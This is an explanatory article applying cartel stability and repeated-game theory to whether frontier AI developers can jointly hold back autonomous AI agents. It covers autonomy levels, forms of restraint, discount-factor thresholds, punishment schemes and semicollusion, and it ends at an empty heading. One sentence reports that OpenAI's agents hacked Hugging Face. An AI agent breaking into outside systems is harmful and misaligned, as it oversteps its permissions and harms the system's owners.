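# Cartel stability theory and how many firms can sustain restraint on autonomous AI agents

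## What restraint on AI autonomy is and why it resembles a cartel's problem

A cartel is a group of rival firms that agree to limit competition, usually by fixing prices or by cutting output to raise them. Each member earns more than it would under open competition, but could earn even more by quietly undercutting the others. Economists use cartel stability theory to work out when such an agreement lasts.

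Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current capability, face a similar choice. They could sell and use AI that acts with less human supervision than it does today, but many of their employees worry about doing so too fast. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees signed a letter asking the US government to help build tools for pacing AI development, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes the obstacle, which is that a lab that slows down alone risks commercial and strategic defeat. So it matters how many of these companies could hold back together, and whether they would keep to it.

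The comparison with cartels has a serious weakness because economists built the theory for prices, which a firm can change back within days, while a new technology is much harder to take back. Cartels also usually harm the public by making customers pay more for less, so economists tend to welcome their collapse. Supporters of restraint on AI want to protect the public and would see a collapse as bad news. Some customers reject that distinction. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports on a suit by paying subscribers who argue that a joint slowdown makes their subscriptions worth less, though they do not object to a company slowing down on its own. According to Lawfare, US courts condemn price fixing outright but weigh benefits against harms for most other agreements, and a coordinated pause among AI labs would be a hard case.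 Cartel theory is still useful here because the incentive to cheat is the same whichever side is right about the purpose.

### AI agents and their autonomy

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools to act on other systems. These tools are programs such as a browser, a command line or a link to a company's customer database. While a chatbot answers a question about flights, an agent can open a browser, compare the flights, fill in the forms and pay. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 30 widely used products. To be included, a system had to be able to make at least three tool calls on its own, change things on a computer, break a broad objective into smaller ones and cope with vague instructions.

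Autonomy is how much an AI agent may do without a person approving its actions. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) distinguish five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They illustrate the levels with one agent, whose model and tools stay the same, helping a user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. When the user is an operator, the user plans the work, and the agent suggests search queries and summarises reports on demand. When the user is a consultant, the agent plans and carries out the research and comes back for feedback and direction. When the user is an observer, the agent makes all the decisions. Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. Restraint depends on this separation, because it allows a developer with a very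 capable model to sell an agent that still stops and asks the user.

### The forms of restraint, and who can see them

Autonomy restraint is a developer's choice to build, use or sell less autonomous AI than it could. In the mildest form, the developer still sells the agent but requires a person to approve some of its actions. Staufer and colleagues found coding agents that ask before they edit a file or run a command, and browser agents that ask only before risky steps such as logins and payments. Perplexity's Comet browser went ahead without asking for such approval once a user had started it. Any customer, including a rival with a subscription, can observe whether an agent asks.

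Customers also have some control over how autonomous agents are, though. HubSpot's business agents require approval by default, but agents triggered by a data change or other event can run in the background without it. A developer therefore restrains autonomy only to the extent that it withholds the option to run agents without approval. Withholding it may require little sacrifice for now, because most real-world applications will probably stay on the lower three of five levels of allowed autonomy, according to *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026). At those levels, agents do not yet do open-ended work on their own.

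A developer can also limit an agent's tools and permissions, for example by letting it read files but not change them, or by confining it to a sandbox, an isolated computer from which it cannot reach other systems. These limits are separate from approval requirements. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs all day without supervision but can use only a calculator, so it is highly autonomous but can do almost nothing. Outsiders can test some of these limits by using the product. They learn less from what developers publish, since Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries in their index.

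Not releasing a model at all is a stronger step. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, told the Council on Foreign Relations that his company delayed its first Claude model by roughly six months because it was unsure of the model's safety properties. Rivals notice a release on the day it happens, so they can tell when a firm breaks a promise not to release. Before that day they know much less, because a company holding a model back looks the same from outside as one with nothing ready. Madhavi Singh, a critic of Anthropic's later consortium around its Claude Mythos model, notes that the model's existence became public through a leak.

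Two further forms of restraint apply inside the company. Frontier developers use their own models to write code and run research, so a developer can hold back by not using a new model to develop the next one. In November 2026 Anthropic set itself a 14-day wait after training any model that advances the frontier, with an exemption for work on safety, security and alignment (making a model's behaviour fit human intentions). A developer can also pause training, either during the long first stage, called pretraining, or only for the training in which a model practises tasks with tools and can act on outside systems. Kahn (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training for two weeks after its agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* describes a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining Anthropic's next model.

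Outsiders cannot easily check either of these. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the Tech Trenches blog, objects that no outsider saw the original November date for Anthropic's training run or will see the day it begins, and that Anthropic itself decides what counts as exempt safety work. The post does accept that something moved, because Anthropic had also disclosed a delay in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. That is a fair reading, and it suggests that an internal pause can become partly credible when lying about it is risky.

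Inspection would reveal more than product releases do. Amodei wants the law to place evaluators with "employee-like access" inside AI companies. Anthropic already let researchers from the nonprofit METR review internal data and interview staff in 2026. They estimated that it was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, which rivals could not have worked out from its product releases. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions by single companies.

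### Two firms and one choice

Suppose there are only two developers, and each must choose whether to hold back or race in the coming period. The profits below are invented, and only their order matters.

| | Firm 2 holds back | Firm 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 holds back** | each earns 10 | Firm 1 earns 2, Firm 2 earns 15 |
| **Firm 1 races** | Firm 1 earns 15, Firm 2 earns 2 | each earns 6 |

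Both firms prefer joint restraint (10 each) to a joint race (6 each), but each earns more by racing, whatever the other does. If Firm 2 holds back, Firm 1 earns 15 by racing and 10 by holding back. If Firm 2 races, Firm 1 earns 6 by racing and 2 by holding back. Firm 2 faces the same choice, so both race and earn 6 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Economists' models of collusion use three of these quantities, though the notation varies. The restraint profit, R, here 10, is what each firm earns per period when all hold back. The open-race profit, A, here 6, is what each earns when none holds back. The deviation profit, D, here 15, is what a firm earns when it deviates, meaning that it alone breaks the restraint.

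In a price cartel R exceeds A because customers pay more, but it is less obvious why AI developers would earn more by holding back. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) offers one reason. In its model, two firms choose how fast to advance their capabilities while safety knowledge improves at its own steady rate. Once the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end both their profits. If that risk is low, racing together pays better than pacing together, so A is larger than R and the firms gain nothing from joint restraint. At intermediate risk the firms may pace or race, depending on what each expects of the other. At high risk racing together is no longer stable, because a leader gains by slowing for a while even against a rival that always races. The table above therefore covers only some of these cases, and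 nobody has measured which one the industry is in.

Fudenberg and Koh also count a disaster only as lost profit for the two firms. The public could lose far more, so restraint may sometimes be good for everyone else but not worth it to the developers. Repeated dealings cannot sustain restraint in those cases, since the firms have nothing to gain from cooperating. The opposite is also possible, because firms that all slow down save on computing and research while their customers have nowhere better to go. That would raise R, as the subscribers fear in their lawsuit.

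### What repetition changes

Real firms meet the same rivals year after year. Economists model this as a repeated game, in which the same firms face the same choice in each period and can react to what happened before. Suppose both firms follow a strategy called grim trigger, in which each holds back until anyone deviates and then never holds back again. A firm that deviates gains 5 in that period, earning 15 instead of 10, but loses 4 in every later period, earning 6 instead of 10.

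Whether the gain outweighs the losses depends on how much the firm values later profit. The discount factor, δ, is the value today of one unit of profit next period, and it lies between 0 and 1. With δ at 0.9, the loss of 4 next period counts as 3.6 today, the same loss a period later counts as 3.24, and all the future losses together count as 36, which is more than the gain of 5. With δ at 0.5, they count as only 4, so the firm gains by breaking the restraint. The critical discount factor, the lowest δ at which no firm gains by deviating, is about 0.56 in this example. A general formula gives it for other payoffs and numbers of firms.

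The discount factor reflects interest rates, but a firm should also give next year's profit less weight if it doubts that the market, or the firm itself, will still exist. Experimenters therefore simulate the repeated game in a laboratory by giving each round a chance of being the last. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), two firms sell the same good at a whole-number price from 0 to 5, and after each round there is a 95% chance of another. In a single round the only stable common prices are 0, 1 and 2, because at a higher price either firm gains by undercutting the other. With repetition, grim trigger can also hold the price at 3 or 4, and at 4 each firm earns 120 a round.

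The threat of retaliation works only if rivals believe it. It is believable here because once one firm races, the other does better by racing too (a payoff of 6 rather than 2). The threat also works only if the firms expect further rounds. If both knew which round was the last, each would race in it. Neither would then have anything to lose by racing in the round before, and the same reasoning would apply to every earlier round, so restraint would fail from the start. Most real firms would also punish less harshly than grim trigger does, and a firm that expects forgiveness after a year has less reason to keep restraining itself.

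Even patient firms may fail to cooperate, because if each expects the other to race in every period, racing is the best reply for both. Repetition makes restraint possible, but something else must lead the firms to choose it.

### Tacit collusion and explicit agreement

Rivals sometimes arrange restraint by communicating. This is an explicit agreement, and it is a cartel when it limits competition. Tacit collusion is restraint that firms keep up without any agreement, because each expects retaliation if it stops. The law treats the two very differently, but the profit calculation behind them differs less. Members of an illegal cartel cannot sue a member that cheats for breach of contract, so their agreement, like the tacit kind, lasts only while keeping it is more profitable than breaking it.

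Talking also helps firms settle what each has promised. Filling stations can collude tacitly because a price is one number on a sign, but no single number describes an AI agent's autonomy. Two developers might both believe they are holding back while one requires approval for every payment and the other only for large ones, and each could mistake the other's practice for cheating. Tacit restraint is probably easiest for a plain act such as releasing a product, and hardest for a rule like Anthropic's 14-day wait, which exempts safety work.

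A company can also hold back regardless of what its rivals do. This is neither tacit collusion nor an agreement, and Anthropic presented its training delay as this kind of choice, a higher standard it set for itself. Such restraint doesn't depend on a threat of retaliation, but it lasts only as long as the company is willing to bear the cost alone.

### Four variables and the evidence on them

Whether restraint lasts beyond the single round in the two-firm table depends mostly on four variables: the number of firms, their patience (the discount factor), the detection lag and market growth. Each extra member usually reduces a firm's share of the joint profit and increases the business it could take by cheating. The detection lag, L, is the time between a deviation and the rivals' response, during which the cheat keeps collecting D. Firms have more to lose by starting a race today if the market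 will be much larger in five years, whereas a boom that is about to end tempts them to cheat while profits are high. Firms outside the restraint, which economists call the fringe, complicate all four variables. Amodei says Chinese models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind American ones.

The evidence on these variables is uneven. Formal models give exact conditions but take the payoffs as given. Laboratory and simulated markets show how people and algorithms respond when the number of firms changes, but only for small stakes and simple goods. Records of real cartels involve real money but over-represent the cartels that authorities caught. The European carmakers who held back emissions technology are closer to the AI case because they restrained a technology. The AI developers' own conduct is the most direct evidence but covers only a few years. Antitrust law determines which of these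 arrangements rivals may discuss openly and which would have to rely on tacit understanding alone.

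## How many firms can hold an agreement: the basic model

In the two-firm example, restraint lasts if the discount factor δ is at least about 0.56. The reasoning behind that figure goes back to Friedman (1971), *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* ("supergame" is another name for a repeated game). Friedman's firms follow grim trigger, and whether they keep their agreement depends only on δ and the three profits R, A and D. A market model that gives those profits for any number of firms therefore also shows how many firms can sustain an agreement.

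### From two streams of profit to one condition

A firm that keeps to the restraint earns R now and R in every later period. Its stream of profit is worth R + δR + δ²R + … today, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). A firm that deviates earns D once and A ever after, so its stream is worth D + δA/(1 − δ). Keeping to the restraint pays at least as well when

R/(1 − δ) ≥ D + δA/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives R ≥ (1 − δ)D + δA, and solving for δ gives the critical discount factor:

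δ ≥ (D − R)/(D − A)

The numerator is what a firm gains by cheating for one period. The denominator is that gain plus R − A, the loss in each later period. For the two-firm example, the formula gives 5/(5 + 4), or 0.56. The firm faces the same choice in every period, so if cheating does not pay today, cheating later does not pay either.

Larger stakes do not make restraint harder to keep in this model if they raise the rewards of cheating and of cooperating in the same proportion. Doubling all three profits, for example, leaves the threshold unchanged. But if R is no higher than A, which may be true for AI developers when the risk of disaster is low, no δ below 1 is high enough to sustain restraint.

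### Price competition and quantity competition

Suppose n firms sell identical products, have the same unit cost, and lose every customer to any rival that charges less. Ordinary competition then drives the price down to cost, so A is zero. If the firms instead hold a high price, they split the joint profit π and R is π/n. A firm that undercuts the others by a cent takes the whole market for one period, so D is practically π. The condition becomes δ ≥ (π − π/n)/π, which simplifies to

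δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003) use this as their basic case in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*. They explain the result by the fact that each firm's share of the collusive profit shrinks with every firm that joins.

Firms may instead compete by choosing how much to produce, with the price settling wherever customers will buy the total. Let the price be a minus total output, let each unit cost c, and write s for a − c. The three profits follow in turn:

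- **R.** Joint profit on a total output Q is Q(s − Q), which is highest at Q = s/2. Each firm produces s/2n and earns s²/4n.
- **A.** Without an agreement, each firm produces the amount that suits it best given what the others produce. That amount is s/(n + 1), and each earns s²/(n + 1)².
- **D.** The other firms still produce (n − 1)s/2n between them. The deviating firm does best by producing half of what remains of s, which is s(n + 1)/4n, and it earns s²(n + 1)²/16n².

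Putting these into the general condition, and cancelling what the numerator and denominator share, leaves

δ ≥ (n + 1)²/((n + 1)² + 4n)

| Number of firms | Critical discount factor, price competition | Critical discount factor, quantity competition |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.75 |

Both columns rise towards 1 as firms join, so at any discount factor below 1 there is a limit to how many firms can sustain the joint profit. The limit is much higher when firms compete on quantity than when they compete on price. At a discount factor of 0.9, it is 33 firms under quantity competition and 10 under price competition. At 0.8, it is 13 and 5.

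The reason is in what happens to the temptation and the punishment as the group grows.

| Number of firms | Price: D as a multiple of R | Price: share of R lost in punishment | Quantity: D as a multiple of R | Quantity: share of R lost in punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 100% | 1.13 | 11% |
| 3 | 3 | 100% | 1.33 | 25% |
| 4 | 4 | 100% | 1.56 | 36% |
| 10 | 10 | 100% | 3.03 | 67% |

Under price competition, a firm that cheats takes all its rivals' customers, so each new member adds R to the temptation. The punishment cannot grow to match, because it already wipes out all profit when there are only two firms. Under quantity competition, rivals have already made their goods and still sell them, so a firm that cheats gains much less. The punishment also becomes harsher as firms are added, because ordinary competition leaves ten firms far less profit than two, and this partly offsets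 the stronger temptation.

The better column for AI agents depends on how customers would behave if only one developer sold agents that work without approval. The price column is closer if most customers would move to that developer at once, and the quantity column is closer if contracts, or a shortage of computing capacity at that developer, would keep most of them where they were. Ivaldi and colleagues treat collusion over capacity as similar to collusion over quantity, though they warn that capacity is slow to build and hard to reverse.

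The thresholds also depend on the length of a period, which is the time rivals take to respond. If δ reflects only an interest rate, ten price-setting firms can sustain an agreement when that rate is below 11% per period, and three firms can when it is below 50%. Hardly any firm faces an interest rate of 11% a month, but investors in a risky company may well want a return of more than 11% a year. So ten firms could sustain an agreement if rivals respond within a month, but might not if they take a year.

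### When firms fall short of the threshold

Under price competition, two firms with a discount factor of 0.6 can sustain the full monopoly price, but three such firms cannot sustain any price above cost. Ivaldi and colleagues point out that this all-or-nothing result is specific to the simple price model. More generally, firms with intermediate levels of patience can sustain part of the restraint.

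MIT OpenCourseWare's *Application: Implicit Cartels*, a chapter of course notes, shows that under quantity competition, firms too impatient to sustain the monopoly output can agree on a somewhat higher one, which leaves less to gain by cheating. With s = 120, ten firms and a discount factor of 0.5, well below the 0.75 in the table, full restraint would earn each firm 360 per period and ordinary competition 119. The firms cannot sustain full restraint, but each can hold its output to about 8.5 units instead of 6 and earn 299, roughly three quarters of the possible gain over competition.

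Developers can restrain autonomy by degrees, so a group too large or too impatient to withhold unsupervised agents altogether might still manage to require agents to get approval for payments and deletions. Even within one model, then, the number of firms that can sustain restraint falls as the restraint becomes stricter.

### Harsher and shorter punishments

Under grim trigger, a firm that cheats earns only ordinary competitive profits afterward, but firms can sometimes threaten worse. Abreu (1986), in *Extremal Equilibria of Oligopolistic Supergames*, worked out the strongest punishment possible when all firms act alike. In this "stick and carrot" scheme, every firm, including those that did not cheat, floods the market for one period after a deviation, and then all return to restraint. If any firm refuses to flood the market, the punishment starts again.

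For two firms with s = 120, R is 1,800, A is 1,600 and D is 2,025. A δ of 0.2 is far too low for grim trigger, because restraint is worth 2,250 in all and cheating is worth 2,425. Suppose instead that a unit costs 2, the price is 122 minus total output, and each firm produces 200 units for one period after a deviation. The price falls to zero and each firm loses 400. They then return to restraint, so the punishment, including that return, is worth −400 + 0.2 × 2,250 = 50. Cheating is now worth 2,025 + 0.2 × 50 = 2,035, which is less than 2,250, so the agreement holds.

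The harshest stick lowers the value of being punished to zero, and no further, because a firm can always stop producing. Replacing A with zero in the general condition gives δ ≥ (D − R)/D. Under quantity competition with low unit costs, the thresholds fall to about 0.11 for two firms, 0.25 for three, 0.36 for four and 0.67 for ten, with the largest drops for small groups. Under price competition, A is already zero, so a harsher punishment leaves the threshold at 1 − 1/n. Cheikbossian and Mahenc (2012) studied stick-and-carrot strategies among firms that face a more efficient outsider and found that a larger group needs a harsher stick to sustain the most cooperation it can.

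The price model also gives the shortest punishment that works. If price-setting firms respond to a deviation by pricing at cost for T periods and then return to the agreement, the agreement holds only if δ + δ² + … + δᵀ is at least n − 1. Every term is below 1, so the price war must last at least n periods, however patient the firms are. With a discount factor of 0.95, two firms need a price war of 2 periods, four firms need 4 and ten firms need 13. Larger groups therefore need longer price wars, during which the firms that kept to the agreement also earn no profit.

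### Why the punishment must be credible

Ivaldi and colleagues set two conditions for retaliation. The cheating firm must lose enough from it to be deterred, and the other firms must find it in their own interest to retaliate once the cheating has happened. Grim trigger meets the second condition, as the two-firm example showed.

The stick is harder to justify, since the punishers lose money too. In the two-firm example, a firm that refuses to flood the market avoids the loss of 400 and earns nothing that period, but it faces the same punishment a period later. Refusing is worth 0.2 × 50 = 10 and taking part is worth 50, so the firm takes part. Abreu (1988), in *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting*, generalized this idea. Each player has one punishment, which begins whenever that player deviates, whether by cheating or by failing to punish a cheat. Sivachandran and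 Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, state the test as an inequality. At every moment, including during a punishment, a player's gain from deviating must not exceed its loss from the punishment that follows.

Punishment can also be harder to sustain in groups of three or more. Two players can each hold down the other's payoff at the same time, but Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, show that three may be unable to do so. Their remedy is to reward the players who carried out the punishment, which works only if the group can reward one player without rewarding all. In their counterexample, three players always receive equal payoffs, so punishing one hurts the others just as much, and the severest threats are not believable however patient the players are. Racing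 on autonomy could come close to this case if its main cost were a shared danger of disaster rather than lost sales.

A firm that cheats can also escape punishment by proposing to start afresh, and the others may accept because punishing it costs them money too. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, found that in many games this prospect strictly limits how much cooperation the players can sustain. It weakens grim trigger too, since two firms that race forever earn 6 each when they could return to earning 10. Communication helps developers agree on restraint, but it also makes it easier for them to forgive a developer that breaks the agreement.

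### The folk theorem and what it leaves open

Friedman's argument shows that patient enough firms can enforce any outcome that earns each of them more than ordinary competition does, by threatening to go back to ordinary competition. Game theorists call results of this kind folk theorems. Fudenberg and Maskin's broader version covers any outcome that gives each player more than the least the others could force on it, provided that the players are patient and, where there are three or more, that the group can reward them separately.

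This result allows almost any outcome. Ten patient firms that compete on price can sustain any price from just above cost to the monopoly price. They can also compete in every period, like two firms that each expect the other to race. Ivaldi and colleagues conclude that theory alone can establish whether firms could collude, but not whether they are colluding.

Meeting the critical discount factor is therefore a necessary but weak condition. At a discount factor of 0.99, the price model allows a hundred firms to hold the monopoly price, and with monthly periods, firms are that patient even at an annual interest rate of about 13%. It is hard to believe that a hundred rivals would manage this without communicating. Farrell (2023), in *The Oligopoly Problem, Trigger Strategies, and "Coordinated Effects"*, likewise objects that repeated-game theory often finds a shared-monopoly equilibrium even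 in very unconcentrated markets. Stable restraint is unlikely if the developers are too numerous or too impatient to meet the condition, but meeting it leaves open whether restraint will occur.

### Reaching an understanding

Farrell traces the problem to the assumption that firms already share an understanding of how everyone will behave. The theory starts there because it looks for equilibria, which are sets of strategies from which no player wants to depart, given what the others are doing. It examines whether firms would stick to their understanding but explains little about how they reach it. Farrell suspects that reaching it is usually harder, especially where the law stops firms from discussing it openly.

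Trigger strategies make the task harder because even a small difference between firms' triggers can start a price war. In Farrell's example, one firm will start a price war if anyone charges less than $100, and another if anyone charges less than $101. The first firm charges $100 in good faith, the second takes that for cheating, and the price war starts after a single period. Developers have no common unit for autonomy, so they could easily set mismatched triggers. The risk grows with the number of firms, since two firms have one pair of expectations to match, four have six pairs and ten have 45.

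Ivaldi and colleagues agree that a larger group has more trouble settling on common terms, particularly when its members differ, but add that economists have written little about this. The experiments point in the same direction. In *Why Factors Facilitating Collusion May Not Predict Cartel Occurrence*, Fonseca, Li and Normann (2018) found that when firms did not talk to each other, two colluded more easily than four or six. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) had AI agents set prices, and with five sellers, prices ended up only 3% above the competitive level.

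The number of firms would matter even if they had no understanding with each other. Farrell revives the lawyer Donald Turner's 1962 argument, in which rivals respond to a price cut simply to win back lost sales. Suppose three equal firms sell 990 units each, and one cuts its price by enough to double its sales. Each rival loses 495 units. If both then cut their prices by enough to regain those sales, half of what they regain comes from the first firm, which keeps only about half of its gain. With a hundred firms, each rival loses 10 units, and the responses of all 99 take back only about 10 of the first firm's 990 extra sales. Even if nobody has threatened it, a firm with two rivals therefore has a reason to hold back that almost disappears when it has 99. This may be the more realistic mechanism for AI developers, because it requires only that a developer expects its rivals to match a more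 autonomous product.

### What competition authorities make of the number of firms

Ivaldi and colleagues wrote their survey for the European Commission's competition department, which used it to judge mergers, and the European Commission (2006) later issued a study that built on it. The number of firms has its most direct legal use in merger control, because a merger removes a competitor and may make it easier for the rest to collude. In the price model, the critical discount factor falls by 25% when three firms become two, by 11% when four become three, and by 6% when five become four, so regulators have most reason to worry about mergers that leave only a few firms. In the quantity model, the falls are closer together, at about 7%, 6% and 5%. Much of the extra danger of going from three firms to two therefore comes from the price model's assumption that a cheating firm takes the whole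 market.

According to the survey, collusion clearly gets harder as the number of competitors grows, other things being equal. But other things are seldom equal, because the number of firms in a market depends on how hard it is to enter and how much the products differ. An industry may have only four firms because entry is very expensive, and that expense would also help the four collude. A firm count from one industry therefore does not carry over to another where the number of firms has different causes.

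Ivaldi and colleagues also rank the number of firms, along with how similar the firms are, below three factors they treat as decisive: barriers to entry, how often the firms interact, and how far innovation drives the market. Where entry is easy, interaction is rare or innovation dominates, they consider collusion unlikely to be a serious concern. Few industries are as driven by innovation as AI development, so on their ranking even two or three developers would struggle to hold an agreement.

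## Why restraint on a technology pays differently from a fixed price

In the price model, firms that compete earn nothing and firms that agree share a monopoly profit, so R exceeds A by construction. The only question is whether the gap is large enough to deter cheating. By contrast, developers who hold back on autonomy might earn more or less than they would in an open race. Their product does less than customers may want, and they still have to pay for computing capacity they ordered in the hope of selling a stronger version.

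### When racing pays almost as well

Suppose restraint earns each firm 10 a period and cheating earns 20. The general condition then depends only on what the firms would earn in an open race.

| Open-race profit (A) | Loss per period after cheating (R − A) | Critical discount factor | Highest interest rate per period at which restraint lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 0.63 | 60% |
| 8 | 2 | 0.83 | 20% |
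| 9.5 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 5% |
| 10 or more | none | none below 1 | none |

The last column comes from the following calculation. A firm that cheats gains D − R once and loses R − A in every later period. At an interest rate r, those losses are worth (R − A)/r today, so cheating is not profitable as long as r is at most (R − A)/(D − R).

If A is 10 or more, a firm that cheats gains now and loses nothing later. Even a very patient firm would cheat, and so would a firm with only one rival, because the number of firms affects the condition only through the three profits. Stick-and-carrot punishments could hold firms to an agreement that earns them less than A, but the firms would have no reason to make such an agreement.

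The public evidence on whether R exceeds A for AI developers is mixed. Axios reports that roughly 40% of the stock market is tied to hopes about AI, so a slowdown could cost the owners a great deal at once. But *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that pacing is "in everyone's interest". Taken at face value, these statements mean both companies prefer R to A. They are weak evidence while nobody can verify a pause, because no company yet has to act on them.

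### What could make holding back the better business

A developer whose agent wrecks a customer's database may have to pay for the damage regardless of what its rivals do, so it has its own reason to be careful even without an agreement. An agreement helps only where one firm's accident also hurts the others, for example by frightening customers away from agents in general.

How this benefit changes with the number of firms depends on how the loss falls on each firm. Suppose the market is worth 20 a period, the firms split it equally whether all race or all hold back, and a lone racer takes all of it. Accidents are then the only reason to hold back. In one version, each racing firm costs every firm, large or small, 0.2 a period, perhaps through higher insurance premiums. In another, each racing firm reduces every firm's sales by 2%.

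| Number of firms | Critical discount factor, fixed loss per firm | Critical discount factor, loss in proportion to sales |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

When each firm's loss from an accident is fixed, larger groups find restraint easier, which reverses the usual result for cartels. If ten firms race, each suffers from the accidents of all ten, whereas a lone cheat adds only its own. When the loss is proportional to sales, each firm's stake shrinks with its market share, and larger groups again find restraint harder. The reversal also requires total accidents to grow with each firm that races. If the danger comes mainly from whichever firm is furthest ahead, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a tenth firm adds little to it.

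Regulation is a similar shared cost. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, counts the fear of costly regulation among the profit motives for safety, though he expects competition to distort them. A law that requires the same paperwork from every developer resembles the fixed loss in the table, but one careless firm can prompt a law that applies to everyone. If each firm, even while holding back, has a 5% chance a year of an incident bad enough to provoke new rules, the chance that at least one firm has such an incident is about 10% with two firms and 40% with ten. A larger group therefore gains less from restraint.

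Developers could also save what they spend on outdoing each other. Steen and Sørgard (2009), in *Semicollusion*, set out a model in which firms advertise to win shares of a market of fixed size. In its simplest version, a firm's share of the customers equals its share of all advertising. If the market is worth M, each of n firms spends M(1/n − 1/n²) and has M/n² left. If none of them advertised, each would keep M/n, while a firm that alone advertised a little would take practically all of M. Putting these profits into the general condition gives

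δ ≥ n/(n + 1)

The threshold is 0.67 for two firms, 0.80 for four and 0.91 for ten, which is higher than in the price model. Each firm's profit under a truce (R) is always n times its profit when all compete (A), so firms gain from a truce whatever their number. Steen and Sørgard mention a possible example in tobacco, where companies' profits apparently rose after the United States banned television advertising for tobacco in 1970. European carmakers may have wanted a similar saving when they held back emissions technology.

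But AI development is only partly like cigarette advertising. In this model, advertising moves customers from one brand to another, while a more capable agent also attracts customers who would not otherwise have bought one. Developers who stop spending give up that growth, and if it is large enough, R falls below A.

Finally, the owners may care about safety and value a lower risk of disaster even if it never shows up in the accounts. This raises R, but it deters cheating less as the group grows. If all firms add equally to the danger, a lone cheater creates half the danger of a full race in a group of two and a tenth in a group of ten. Concern for safety can even work against restraint. Felstead points out that each lab may believe it is more careful than its competitors and conclude that it should keep going. Anthropic similarly says that pausing alone would only change who the front-runner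 is. A company that thinks this way would see a rival's lead as a safety risk as well as a loss of sales.

### Agreeing on one thing and competing on the rest

Semicollusion is when rivals cooperate on some choices and compete on others, and it can have perverse results. Germany's coal producers formed a legal cartel in 1919 that fixed total output and gave each member a quota in proportion to its capacity. Every member then built more capacity to win a bigger quota, until the industry had about 25% more capacity than it needed at the height of the boom.

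Steen and Sørgard illustrate this with a model by Chaim Fershtman and Neil Gandal. Two firms first build capacity and then sell identical goods, and customers buy 1 − p units at price p. If a unit of capacity costs 0.1, competing firms each build 0.3, sell all of it at a price of 0.4 and earn 0.09. If they instead agree on the monopoly price of 0.5 and divide sales in proportion to capacity, each builds 0.625, sells 0.25 and earns 0.0625. Both earn less under the agreement, so A is above R. The higher price makes each customer worth more, so the firms build extra capacity to win customers, and that capacity costs more than the extra revenue they earn. Developers who agreed to limit autonomy but still competed by building computing capacity could waste part of their gain in the same way.

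In theory, cooperating on development and competing on sales is safer for the firms. They make their development decisions jointly, knowing how they will compete afterward, and can always agree to do what they would have done anyway. So they cannot end up worse off if all keep to the agreement.

Schinkel and Spiegel (2017), in *Can collusion promote sustainable consumption and production?*, studied this case because competition authorities were considering whether to let firms agree on greener products. In their model, two firms first choose how much to invest in sustainability, which customers will pay extra for, and then choose how much to sell. The figures below use their formulas and assume moderately close substitutes and an invented market size.

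| What the two firms agree on | Sustainability of each product | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74 | 2,098 |
| Sustainability only | 47 | 2,353 |
| Output only | 100 | 1,667 |
| Both | 50 | 2,500 |

Firms that agree on sustainability provide the least of it. Part of the reason to make a greener product is to take customers from the other firm, and an agreement removes that reason. Firms that agree only on output compete harder on sustainability, and with these figures they earn less than with no agreement, much as in the capacity example. Schinkel, Spiegel and Treuren (2022), in *Production Agreements, Sustainability Investments, and Consumer Welfare*, also allowed sustainability to change production costs and found that any output agreement that would benefit customers would be unprofitable for the firms.

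The implications for AI depend on what customers will pay for. The algebra applies to any costly feature that buyers value, not only sustainability. If they value autonomy, developers who agree on autonomy will provide less of it, as supporters of restraint want, and earn more. With the figures above, R is 12% higher than A. A firm that cheated would earn about 2,638, so the critical discount factor is 0.53 if the other firm can respond in the next period.

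If customers pay extra for agents that ask first and behave carefully, competition already pushes developers to supply them, and an agreement among developers on how careful agents should be would probably make the agents less careful. In *Corporate Social Responsibility by Joint Agreement* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021), Schinkel and Leonard Treuren report that agreements on the level of responsibility reduce it even when firms are intrinsically motivated to be responsible.

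Schinkel and Spiegel find an exception when one firm's good conduct improves the reputation of the whole industry. Each firm then does too little on its own, because part of the benefit goes to its rival. In their example, an agreement raises sustainability above the competitive level once more than a quarter of the benefit spills over to the rival. An accident that frightens customers away from all agents is a similar spillover, so an agreement to prevent such accidents has a better chance of improving safety than an agreement on features that customers can judge for themselves.

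### Why a lead is hard to punish

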